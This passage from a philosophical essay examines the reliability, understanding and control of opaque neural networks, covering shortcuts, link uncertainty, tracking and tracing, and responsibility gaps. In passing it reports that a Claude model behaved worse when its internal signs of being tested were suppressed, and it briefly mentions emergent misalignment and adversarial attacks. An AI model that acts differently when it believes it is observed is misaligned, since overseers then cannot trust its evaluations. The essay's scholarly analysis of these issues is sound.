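Doboszewski and Elder are optimistic that people can establish the reliability of opaque methods in many other sciences too. It is harder to be optimistic about a chatbot. Its developers can test it on arithmetic or translation, where they can get the answers in other ways, but its users soon ask it about other things. Often the only independent check on an answer is the user's own knowledge, and people tend to ask about things they don't know. Doboszewski and Elder also point out that a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm.

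### When a good record misleads

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing an opaque program's result if a reliable method produced it. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm and includes formal methods, measures of performance, the competence of the experts involved and the habits of their field.

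The best argument for this view is that seeing how an algorithm works isn't enough to justify believing it. Durán discusses an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. If transparency justified belief, someone who could see how the algorithm worked would be justified in accepting its verdicts. A reliabilist would reject them because the algorithm is unreliable. The point holds for any readable model, since a programmer can understand every step of an unreliable rule.

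But whether a model is right "most of the time" depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a spam filter is right about 98 per cent of all mail but only 60 per cent of mail in Welsh, which makes up one message in a hundred. Someone who gets a message in Welsh could cite either figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every attempt to justify a belief by the reliability of the method behind it. In practice the narrower figure is usually more useful, but programmers have it only if they thought to test Welsh separately.

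This problem is worse when a network takes a shortcut, getting the right answers from something that has little to do with the subject. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Suppose a test set contains 500 wolves and 500 dogs, with snow behind 95 per cent of the wolves and 5 per cent of the dogs. A network that detects only snow will get 95 per cent of these pictures right, but it will call every animal a dog in photographs taken in summer. Testing it on more winter pictures would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy on such pictures but would not reveal this failure.

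People can guess that snow might matter, but sometimes they have no such guess. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned from about a million galaxies in 2,000 simulated universes. It could estimate the density of matter in the whole universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on those from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Since the network is opaque, nobody can easily tell what differed between the two sets. The network would have done very well on more galaxies from the same simulations, but that wouldn't show whether it works on the real universe, which belongs to neither set.

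A reliabilist can reasonably answer that a track record counts only for the conditions in which people compiled it, and that competent experts will test under other conditions too. But experts have to know which conditions might matter, and looking inside a model can help them find out. Researchers learned to test a wok classifier with noodles only after they had mapped its activations. Being tested can itself be a condition that matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of being tested, whereas platelets don't behave better because they are being observed. Programmers can therefore rely on a model without looking inside it under conditions where they have tested it well, but they may misjudge which other conditions those results apply to.

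### Understanding the subject and understanding the model

People may learn nothing from a reliable model. Sullivan asks whether opacity is the reason, and begins with a model that isn't opaque. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, although the rule allowed every coin to stay in a local minority.

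Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, without any discriminating institutions. It doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way. That would require evidence that people's preferences affect where they move, and researchers found some only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence linking a model to the world "link uncertainty". Knowing more about the program would not reduce this uncertainty. The model works equally well on a computer or with coins, and nobody needs to follow a particular coin's path.

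Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to what they understand.
- Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test distinguishes few patients. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, as well as on signs of disease.
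- A third guessed from photographs on dating sites whether people identified as gay. Given five pictures of each person, it could pick out the gay one of two men 91 per cent of the time, and of two women 83 per cent. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect sexual orientation. But some of what it used was grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

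People learn much more from the first network than from the third, and Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty limits understanding more than opacity does. The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but it can't show how much opacity matters because all three networks are equally opaque. To find that out, we would need to compare two models with equally good links to the world, one readable and one not.

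The argument from Schelling's board doesn't quite fill this gap. Its users can ignore the details because they know the rule that every coin follows, but people don't know the rule that a trained network follows. Sullivan accepts that a total black box would prevent understanding, but thinks programmers know enough if they know how they trained a network and can use rough tools, such as maps showing which parts of an image affected its answer. That may be enough for the melanoma network, but evidence about how moles look supports it only if the network relies on how they look, so somebody has to check what it relies on. Opacity can therefore be one reason link uncertainty persists.

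A dermatologist wants to understand skin cancer, but a programmer often wants to understand the network itself. Sullivan sets aside the question of understanding the network, but agrees that hidden details can prevent such understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that explanations produced after training can, in the right conditions, give people a general grasp of an opaque model, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does. This seems too strict if an explanation holds up under an intervention like the one with Sacramento, at least for the step that the researchers changed.

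### Whether there is anything to translate

Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, thinks that what a network has learned may have no equivalent in human terms. Sullivan and most interpretability researchers assume that people could translate it if they had better tools. One of Fazi's examples is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Another is a network that reads handwriting. A person recognises a zero as an upright oval, but the network builds its own patterns of light and dark pixels, which no programmer would have thought of.

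Fazi calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied this word to successive scientific theories, where a term in one may have no equivalent in another. Like them, she doesn't mean that comparison is impossible. She also follows Kuhn in distinguishing translation from interpretation. People may be able to make sense of a foreign term even if their own language has no word for it.

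The term "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where the standard example is the side and diagonal of a square. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, and no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. But we can approximate the diagonal as closely as we like, for example as between 1.414 and 1.415 times the side. So even if Fazi is right that an exact translation doesn't exist, a description in human terms might be good enough for any practical purpose. She wants a more radical notion than the mathematical one, but that notion would need a separate argument that such approximations fail.

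The network that adds by going round a circle is evidence against the pessimistic reading. People don't add that way and didn't teach the network to, but they can describe its method with school trigonometry. Language models should also be easier to understand than AlphaGo Zero, because they learn largely from what people have written. However, researchers can describe only the patterns they have managed to interpret, so their successes may make the rest of a model seem easier to understand than it is. Fazi's claim is probably best treated as a prediction that some important part of a large model will have no short description, and nobody knows yet whether it's true.

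### Tracking and tracing

Humphreys feared that people would lose their central place in inquiry as well as their understanding. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, quote his remark that computational methods "push humans away from the center of the epistemological enterprise". Telescopes took over some of the work of the eyes, but people still did the reasoning. With neural networks, Humphreys thought, the machine also constructs the representations, and people may be unable to translate them into terms they understand.

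Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies by asking what control over a scientific method consists of. He adapts two conditions from a debate about autonomous weapons, both of which come in degrees. Tracking requires that a method meet standards that scientists in the field accept, and that they be able to establish whether it does. Tracing requires that at least some of them be able to follow how the method reaches its results. Shortcuts are a failure of tracking, since no medical standard supports labeling a scan "cancer" because of a stray mark. Ratti's example of a tracing problem is the adversarial attack, in which someone changes a few pixels and the network gives a wrong answer that people couldn't anticipate because its calculations are too complex.

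Ratti argues that opacity prevents control only for some purposes. To explain a cancer, biologists have to say which molecules act on which others, and they can't match the parts of a large network to such a mechanism. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's types with clinical and laboratory measurements. Tracking then succeeds even though the network is just as opaque. He says that a similar argument applies to tracing but doesn't give it, so this part of his reply to Humphreys is incomplete.

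His second argument is that people still make many of the choices that shape a system, including what counts as doing well. A spam filter's precision, P, is the share of the messages it flags that really are spam, and its recall, R, is the share of all spam that it flags. A common measure combines the two:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

The programmer chooses β, and a larger value gives more weight to recall. Suppose one filter has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. If β is 2, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. If β is ½, the scores are reversed. Somebody has to judge whether losing a real message is worse than reading an unwanted one, because that can't be calculated from the formula.

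These decisions keep people involved, but people can make them without controlling what the system learns. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment chose every part of their experiment, and the result still surprised them. Ratti himself says that scientists who use networks may come to care more about prediction, because networks predict well and explain badly. Using the tool would then influence the standards by which they judge it.

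The two-word spam filter fully meets the tracing condition, since anyone can work out why it gives a message the probability it does. Tracking is easy to assess, because people can compare the filter's answers with their own opinion of each message. The filter does badly on tracking because it never gives any message more than a 0.5 chance of being spam. Ratti would accept this result, since he says control doesn't guarantee success and only makes failures easier to spot. With a realistic filter that weighs thousands of words, people can still trace the sum, but they may not recognise anything in it as a reason, as Burrell found with "our" and "click".

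Whether indirect knowledge of a language model is enough depends on the task. If the model writes a program that must pass certain tests, people can check whether it passes without knowing how the model wrote it. If the model gives medical advice, doctors may disagree about the standard, and they can judge only a sample of the answers. Tracing how the model produced an answer is harder still. Engineers can repeat every multiplication, but Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them insight into only a minority of the prompts they tried. A programmer therefore has a fair amount of control over some uses of the model and very little over others, and she may not know in advance which kind she is facing.

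Styger and colleagues are surely also right that displacement comes in degrees, depending on which tasks people hand over. But they add that people cannot hand over the creation, testing and interpretation of machine-learning results to machine learning itself, and current practice already contradicts much of this. Language models write training data, label features and judge other models' answers, and AI agents run experiments on individual neurons. People still decide what to investigate and whether to believe the results, though they increasingly base these decisions on reports that models have written.

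### Answering for what nobody wrote

People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. When a learning machine does something its makers did not program and could not foresee or control, it may seem unfair to blame anyone, and there may be nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, reject the idea that responsibility can disappear in this way. They say a machine that takes over a person's job takes over only the tasks, and "Responsibility may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated." They write mainly about military officers deciding whether to use an opaque system. In their view, an officer should by default not use one, but doing so becomes reasonable if she would otherwise face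 more decisions than she can make well and no colleague or more predictable system can help. Even then, she should limit where, when and against what it operates, for instance by letting it fire only at incoming missiles.

Such limits matter when a system makes a mistake. Wood and Rebera imagine one that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If a human guard has to look at the video before anyone acts, the mistake does no harm. If the same system controls a weapon, there may be no time to stop it. The system is equally opaque in both cases, so an officer who can't remove the opacity can still limit the damage by choosing how to use the system.

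They also think that people can get to know an opaque system as a handler does a dog, by learning the signs that it is near the limit of its abilities. This probably works for systems that stay the same. But a company can replace a model overnight, and Wood and Rebera mention that developers may retrain systems faster than anyone can review them. An experienced user's intuition, like a test score, is a kind of record and can mislead in new conditions.

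Programmers who release a model can't say why it gave a particular harmful answer, and in that sense they can't answer for it, but they can say which tests they ran, which uses they warned against, and what they did when the first complaints arrived. They can also foresee kinds of failure without foreseeing any single one. After 10,000 clean tests, a programmer knows that a million uses could still include hundreds of failures, and if one of them could kill somebody, she ought to plan for it. Indirect knowledge is enough for that planning, so programmers can't easily excuse a harmful answer by saying they didn't write it.

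Not understanding a model is a better excuse when nobody knew that the kind of failure existed. Before Betley and colleagues published their results in 2025, a programmer who fine-tuned a model on careless code could hardly have expected it to give malicious replies in ordinary conversation. A programmer who does the same now can be expected to check for this. People can therefore fairly demand more of her as researchers discover more, even if she understands her own model no better than before.

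She also can't fulfill the duty alone. Wood and Rebera observe that hardly any user knows both the technology and the field in which they apply it. The same is true of most programmers. A hospital's doctors know which mistakes would be dangerous, while the developer knows what the training data left out. If the developer doesn't share that knowledge, the doctors can't set sensible limits, and the developer is partly to blame for what happens, even though it didn't write the advice.
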